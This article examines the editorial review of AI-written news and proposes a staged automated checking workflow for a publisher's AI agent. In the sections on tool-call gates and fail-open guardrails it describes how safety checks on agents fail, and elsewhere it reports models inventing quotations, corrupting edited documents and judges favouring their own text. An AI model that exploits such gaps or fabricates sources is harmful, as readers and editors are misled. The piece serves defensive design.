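Editors often argue about whether AI may write an article at all, which is separate from whether somebody has to check it. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* added a note to a professor's opinion column, saying that using AI to shorten the draft had broken its rules. Less than two weeks later, *The Wall Street Journal* defended a column that an investor had written with AI, arguing that the opinion was the investor's own. Both writers were outside contributors. The *Journal* says that a journalist reviews any work with AI input before it appears, so the two papers disagree much more about authorship than about review.

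Few editors argue openly for publishing AI text that nobody has read. The clearest defence comes from the product side of the Washington Post, where a spokesperson told Tani that digital products go through a test phase and that the Post had clearly labelled the podcasts as a beta version. Personalization is also among the features users request most often, according to a product manager at a rival company. No newsroom could afford to have an editor approve a separate briefing for every listener, so requiring a person to read everything would rule out the product.

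The newsroom replied that a label does not excuse a false quotation. Some Post staff said that a human journalist would lose their job for such errors. One editor called it astonishing that the paper had gone ahead, especially just after the White House had launched a website attacking journalists over mistakes. A test phase works well for faults that users can see, such as a button that doesn't respond, but listeners cannot tell that a quote is invented, so user complaints will reveal only a small part of the errors.

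In 2025 the broadcaster VRT found that some of the writers credited by the Belgian publisher of *Elle* and *Marie Claire* were AI-generated profiles. An executive explained that the company was testing articles written entirely by AI and published without editorial review. Nearly half of the articles *Marie Claire* had published in Belgium that year appeared under one invented name. The publisher then replaced the invented names and added a notice that its editorial team reviews and edits the AI content.

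At Cleveland.com, a local news site in Ohio, reporters send their notes to a "rewrite desk", where a specialist has a version of ChatGPT draft the article. The specialist and the reporter then both check the draft. In CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), Leila Atassi, the editor in charge, says the desk saves reporters enough time for an extra day in the field. She acknowledges that the model makes things up, most often in quotes, but says no such error has been published.

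This arrangement has an advantage over ordinary editing because the reporter was at the interview and has the notes. The claim of no published errors is harder to assess because it came from the desk's own supervisor, about six weeks after the work began. If the desk had published 100 stories by then, finding no errors would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The site also made a different mistake in September 2026, when it put a reporter's name on a story that the reporter had neither written nor seen.

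Cleveland.com's top editor, Chris Quinn, compares AI to a spreadsheet program and sees no more reason to disclose the use of one than the other. The comparison is weak when it comes to checking, because a spreadsheet doesn't invent a figure when a cell is empty. Gina Chua, who studies AI in journalism at the City University of New York, thinks AI can write acceptable simple stories, and that they will be better if a person reviews them before publication.

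*The New York Times* treats the published article as a "red line" for AI but lets staff use it for other tasks, such as brainstorming headlines for search engines, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. The German Press Agency, dpa, requires at least two of its journalists to read and edit every item. Fact-checkers interviewed for a study in the European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-checking* insist that people remain responsible for all content. They treat AI as a supporting tool and regard programs that detect AI-written text as unreliable. Even a perfect detector would not help much with accuracy, because it would flag a correct AI summary and pass a false sentence written by a person.

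Newsroom staff object to the work that checking requires. At McClatchy, writers have to compare machine-written copy with their own reporting and catch mistakes they would never have made themselves. Doing this properly takes up much of the time saved, and writers in a hurry may approve the text after a quick look. Testers in Anthropic's study similarly approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

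Newsrooms sometimes seem to publish text without even a quick look. In May 2026 *The Telegraph* published a paragraph in which a chatbot offered two more subheadings for the article, and in July the local news site Bristol Live left a chatbot's offer of alternative headlines in a Facebook post. A fixed rule that searched for such phrases could have caught both.

The evidence supports human sign-off for any AI text that contains quotations or claims about real people, but only if the person signing has the source open. Rosenbaum's editors read the book carefully and still passed quotations that they could not have judged without the sources. A program can compare quotations with their sources word for word on every draft. An editor still has to decide whether a shortened quotation is fair, whether to call the person quoted, and whether a published mistake needs a correction that readers can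 see.

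## An automated article workflow, with each check in its place

Suppose a publisher has an AI agent write 100 short articles a day, including the item about the recalled blood-pressure medicine. The example workflow below applies the checks described so far in sequence, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### From assignment to correction

| Step | What the check needs | Response to a flag | If the check fails to run |
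|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen the brief | The request and the publisher's rules | Send it back to the editor | Hold the assignment |
| 2. Scan retrieved pages | Each page, its address and its date | Block pages with planted instructions; attach a warning to old ones | Leave the page out |
| 3. Check tool calls | The call, the agent's written limits, facts about the target | Block and tell the agent why; after repeated blocks, alert a person | Allow searches; block any call that changes something |
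| 4. Extract claims from the draft | The full draft | Add any sentence that the list of claims leaves out | Treat every sentence as a claim |
| 5. Test that sources exist | Each reference and several databases | Repair the details once, then send to a person | Retry, then send to a person as "not checked" |
| 6. Test support | Each claim and saved copies of its sources | Repair the claim or its source and test again, then send to a person | Retry, then send to a person as "not checked" |
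| 7. Test completeness | A list of required facts, second sources and replies | Repair from the research file, or ask a reporter | An editor goes through the list |
| 8. Screen for harmful or unlawful content | The full text and the results of steps 5 to 7 | Send to an editor or a lawyer | Hold the article |
| 9. Human sign-off | The text beside its sources, with all open flags | The editor changes or rejects the article | The article stays a draft |
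| 10. Publish | The exact version that the editor approved | Block any other version | The article stays a draft |
| 11. Monitor | Complaints, changes to cited pages, a random sample of claims | Correct the article visibly or withdraw it | Alert the editor on duty |

The brief comes first because it sets the limits that the tool-call check enforces. In step 2, leaving out a suspicious page usually does little harm because the search returns others. The recall notice has no substitute, so a person should look at it if the scan flags it.

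Ordinary code should handle as much of step 3 as it can. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that check the proposed call and the current state of the system against a fixed condition. They are meant to catch forbidden changes that a tool would make without reporting an error, such as deleting a colleague's page. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studied lightweight checks on shell commands and code edits. The exact checks raised no false alarms, and all the errors came from the other checks. Exact checks should therefore run first, so that a model judges only the calls they leave unsettled. The checks in *GuardianAgentBench* also receive the agent's current plan, which helps show whether a call is necessary, although Anthropic withholds such text from its own classifier.

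The model writes the draft after step 3, and the tool-call check stays on until publication. The check that sources exist comes before the check that they support the claims, because a program can't compare a claim with a source that doesn't exist. The completeness check comes after the support check because a repair can create an omission, such as a deleted batch number. The legal screen follows the completeness check because the risk in publishing an accusation depends partly on the evidence for it and on whether the accused had a chance to reply.

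Each repair needs a limit of one or two attempts. In the audit of answers about heart disease, repeated rewriting turned some correct claims into wrong ones.

### When a check fails to run

A database may not respond, or a model may return a verdict that the program cannot interpret. A system that lets the item through in such cases fails open, and one that holds the item fails closed.

OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails software says the system fails open by default. If a guardrail can't run, for instance because the configuration names a model that doesn't exist, the request continues as though the guardrail had found nothing wrong. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, and developers have to turn on a strict mode to get an error instead. Under the default, a typo could disable the publisher's support check for weeks while the records showed no flags.

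Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program calls a model and acts on its reply. Code checked something both before and after the call in 82% of these places, but only 5.3% met every requirement the team had derived for the call. In 130 cases the program's behaviour conflicted with a requirement, and fail-open handling accounted for 44% of these conflicts.

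STORM, a system that writes articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. Google's Gemini CLI, a programming agent, has an optional check that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. The check allows the call if the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Two later safeguards would stop the call if the check reported an error, but the check returns an ordinary approval instead, so they never act.

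The remedy is to approve only when the check returns the one expected answer, and to record any other result as "not checked". Weng and colleagues triggered 38 faults of various kinds in running systems, and enforcing the missing requirement in code stopped them all.

Failing closed also delays publication. If the support check fails to run on 1% of claims, a system that holds the whole article whenever this happens will hold 26% of articles with 30 claims. One retry reduces this to 0.3% if the failures are independent. During an outage the retry fails as well, so somebody needs the authority to publish without the check. An editor who has read the recall notice should be able to release an urgent warning to patients, with the editor's name and reason recorded.

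### Why source checks run again after the last edit

A verdict applies only to the text that the check examined. If an editor later asks a model to improve the style, the model may change the facts.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them make a complicated edit to a document and then reverse it, which should have restored the original. After one round of this, the three best models scored 94% to 97% for similarity to the original. After ten rounds, they had lost about a quarter of the content on average, mostly through a few severe errors. The models date from early 2026 or before, and the edits were more extensive than a light polish, so the damage to a short news item would probably be smaller.

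A check that compares the new draft with the old one may miss a change in the strength of a claim. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested this by planting a single change in a passage, such as turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether the passage still had the same meaning, first with only that change and then with all the surrounding sentences reworded too. Rewording raised the share of wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved one passage even though its explanation mentioned that "often" had become "always".

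A short checklist of details for the judges to check, such as qualifications, frequency and scope, reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. With it, three of the four judges approved at most one altered passage each, but the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, still approved 19 of 80. Kaliutau did not measure how often the checklist leads judges to reject a sound paraphrase, and many of the rewrites contained changes in meaning besides the planted one. The checklist is still worth adding because it takes only a few lines of instructions.

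The publisher can enforce the rule with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if any character changes. The system stores the fingerprint of the version that passed the checks and the editor approved. The publishing tool refuses any text with a different fingerprint, and every later edit sends the article back to step 4. A program can repeat the exact tests on quotations, numbers and links for the whole article in seconds. For the support check, the judge should receive the source passage beside each changed sentence, because comparing two drafts would miss an error that was already in the first.

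### An illustrative day

Suppose the 100 articles contain 30 claims each and 2% of the claims are unsupported. That makes 60 unsupported claims and 2,940 sound ones. A support check with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 54 of the unsupported claims, misses 6 and flags 147 sound ones. At four minutes a flag, reviewing the 201 flags takes 13.4 hours, or most of a working day for two people.

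The false flags also accumulate within each article. If errors are independent, the chance that the check flags at least one claim in an article with 30 sound claims is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 78.5%

Stopping every flagged article would therefore stop most of the articles with no errors. It makes more sense to attach each flag to its claim, so that the editor resolves that one sentence and the article continues.

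A second check on the flagged claims reduces the work, but by less if it repeats the first check's mistakes. The middle row below assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. The last row uses results from the cardiology audit, in which a stronger model upheld 82% of the first model's correct flags and 48% of its false ones.

| Set-up | Errors caught | Errors missed | False flags | Review time | Chance of flagging a sound article |
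|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 54 | 6 | 147 | 13.4 hours | 78.5% |
| Second check, independent mistakes | 49 | 11 | 7 | 3.7 hours | 7% |
| Second check, rates from the audit | 44 | 16 | 71 | 7.7 hours | 52% |

At the audit's rates, the second check saves nearly six hours of review but lets ten more errors through. That may be acceptable for match reports. For health news, the publisher could use the second check only to decide which flags the editor sees first.

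### What a false stop and a miss cost

A publisher can work out when to stop an item from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that the item is bad, c_FP the cost of stopping a good item and c_FN the cost of letting a bad one through. Stopping the item has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP, because the stop is a mistake only if the item is good. Letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. Stopping is cheaper when *p* × c_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) × c_FP, which rearranges to

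*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose that wrongly stopping a claim in a sports summary costs $5 in an editor's time and delay, while missing an unsupported claim costs $20 because somebody has to correct the score. The system should then stop a claim if the chance that it is unsupported is above 5/25, or 20%. On the illustrative day, 54 of 201 flagged claims are unsupported, or 27%, so the system should stop a flagged claim. If only 1% of all claims were unsupported, the chance for a flagged claim would fall to 15%, and it would be cheaper to publish it and correct it if necessary.

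For a claim that a named manager hid complaints about the medicine, a false stop might cost $50 because a senior editor has to review the claim, while a miss might cost $50,000 in legal fees and damages. The threshold is then about 0.1%. Of the 2,799 claims that pass the check, 6 are unsupported, or 0.2%. That rate is above the threshold, so a person has to verify the accusation even if it passes the check.

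These costs are invented, and money is a poor measure of the harm to someone an article falsely accuses. But the threshold for the accusation is so low that halving or doubling the cost of a miss would not change the decision. *p* also has to be a real probability. A detector's score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of error, so the publisher has to check what share of claims with that score turned out to be wrong.

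### When checkers make the same mistakes

If two checks look for the same fault and make independent mistakes, their miss rates multiply. Checks that miss 10% and 5% of unsupported claims would together miss 0.5%. But their false flags add up if a flag from either one stops the article. Six checks that each wrongly stop 2% of good articles would together stop about 11%.

Language models often share mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact rate at which two checks both accept a false claim:

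joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, the joint rate can be as high as 5%, which happens when the first check misses every claim the second one misses. In tests of 15 open-weight models, the correlation between written verdicts averaged 0.25. At that value the joint rate is 2.1%, more than four times the 0.5% rate under independence. Over a 30-day month with 60 unsupported claims a day, both checks would miss about 38 claims instead of 9.

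Using models from different companies helps little. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation between classifiers trained on the models' activations fell from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both classifiers accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another fitting method. The accuracy of each check mattered at least as much as how different the checks were.

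*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake. The support check in this workflow should therefore judge each claim against the saved source, not from memory.

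A large panel of models does not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one implies the other. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of the shared errors may come from the test itself, because Kohli chose to include items on which people disagree and counted the majority's answer as correct. A panel might do better on clear factual claims. But the best single judge did about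 as well as the panel or better on all three sets of sentences, which is a reason to try one good checker before paying for a panel.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. A program gives both checkers a claim and its opposite, for instance that the batch reached pharmacies before April and that it arrived in April or later. If both checkers accept both statements, they share an error. The test misses cases where both accept the false statement and reject the true one.

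A related problem is that a model may favor its own article when checking it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. A model's high score for its own text does not prove bias, because the text may be better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the model's scores with trusted judgments of the same answers.

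*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) seems to contradict the medical result. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that carried no writing style, and without labels they did not favour their own selections. With labels, they gave higher scores to anything marked as their own and lower scores to anything marked as another model's, whatever its real source. The two results are consistent if the preference comes partly from style and partly from labels. The publisher may therefore be able to reduce the bias by removing the labels and giving the checker short, plainly worded claims instead of the finished prose. This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested it on news articles.

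A second check is most useful when it relies on different evidence than the first. A program that searches the recall notice for "4471" will not repeat a language model's misreadings, and neither will a reporter who phones the manufacturer.

### Removing claims until an error target is met

Conformal methods use past articles to set the threshold so that the share of articles with an unsupported claim stays below a chosen limit. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced this approach for text written by language models.

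The publisher first has people label every claim in *n* past drafts as supported or unsupported. A scoring program also gives each claim a confidence score. For each draft, the publisher records the highest score that any unsupported claim received, then sorts these *n* numbers from lowest to highest. If the limit is *α*, the threshold is the number in position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

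In new drafts, the filter removes every claim that scores at or below the threshold. With 50 past drafts and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the 46th-lowest number. A new draft's highest-scoring unsupported claim is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among the old ones, so the chance that the filter removes it is at least 46/51, or 90.2%. If the filter removes that claim, it also removes all the other unsupported claims, which score no higher.

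The guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that the new draft might just as well have been one of the past drafts. The assumption fails if the publisher labels sports reports and then applies the threshold to medical news. It can also fail when the publisher changes the writing model.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers the average over all articles. Suppose 90% of articles are sports reports and 10% are accusations, and that 93% of the sports reports and 63% of the accusations contain only supported claims. The average is 90%, so the publisher meets its target even though 37% of the accusations contain an unsupported claim.

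In the original tests, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4 biographies with no unsupported claims from about 30% to 80% while keeping roughly half of the claims. Stricter targets remove many more claims. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested systems that search several times before answering. With a 95% target, the share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from 56–76% to about 96%, but the filter kept only 4–31% of the claims.

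An answer with no claims left counts as fully supported, which inflates the headline figures. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) repeated their experiment with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, in an agent that decides when to search again. On real search questions, the 95% target left only 17% of answers with any content, and 89% of those were fully supported. Counting the empty answers raises the success rate to 98%, but only about 15 of every 100 questions got a fully supported answer with any content, compared with 65 before filtering. Each threshold came from only 30 labelled answers, so at the 95% target it was the highest of 30 numbers, and one unusual answer could set it.

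In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke the assumption. When they set the threshold with claims from a different model, or replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target. Adding similar false claims to the labelled data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. They found that small entailment models scored claims about as well as language models that need over 100 times as much computation.

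Removing sentences from an article has another drawback, because later sentences may depend on them. If the filter deletes the sentence that names the manufacturer, a later sentence beginning "The company" may seem to refer to a different company. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning, where one step often depends on another.

On the illustrative day, 55% of articles would contain no unsupported claims before any check. If editors resolved every flagged claim correctly, 94% would, and no supported claims would be lost. A conformal filter therefore makes sense for optional material, such as a background box, when no editor is available. For the main article, the publisher can use the same threshold to decide which claims an editor has to look up.

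### Measuring error rates in use

When editors review every flag, the publisher learns how many of the flags are correct. It learns nothing about the unsupported claims that passed. Readers' complaints reveal few of them. The publisher therefore needs to check a random sample of passed claims as well:

estimated misses = passed claims × (errors found in the sample / claims in the sample)

detection rate = errors caught / (errors caught + estimated misses)

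Suppose an editor checks 50 randomly chosen passed claims a day for 30 days and finds 3 errors among the 1,500. With 2,799 passed claims a day, the estimate is 5.6 misses a day and a detection rate of 91%. Because this estimate rests on only three errors, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 a day, which puts the detection rate between 77% and 98%. Even this imprecise estimate takes 100 hours of checking, at four minutes a claim.

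The editor can use the same hours better by checking a larger share of risky claims and a smaller share of others, such as match results. Claims that scored just below the threshold probably contain more errors than the rest, and errors in accusations or medical advice do more harm. The publisher then estimates the number of missed errors in each group separately and adds up the estimates. Every group needs some checks, including the claims with the best scores, because a mistake that the writing model and the checker share will often score well.

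The auditors should receive flagged and passed claims mixed together, without the check's verdicts. Otherwise they may look less carefully at claims that have already passed. The log should count items marked "not checked" separately, since adding them to the passes would hide a broken check.

The publisher also has to measure again after changing the writing model, the checker, the instructions or the mix of subjects. In their study of correlated errors, Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend testing each combination of model and judge against known answers, because a judge can be more lenient with some models than with others.

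Planting known errors gives a faster result. If the publisher puts errors into 100 sound claims and the check catches 90 of them, the detection rate for that kind of error is probably between 82% and 95%. Kaliutau recommends this way of testing checks on meaning. The test can show within an hour that an update has broken something, but it can't replace the random sample, because detectors in the TRIVIA+ study did much better on errors written deliberately than on natural ones. The planted errors belong in copies that the publishing tool cannot post.
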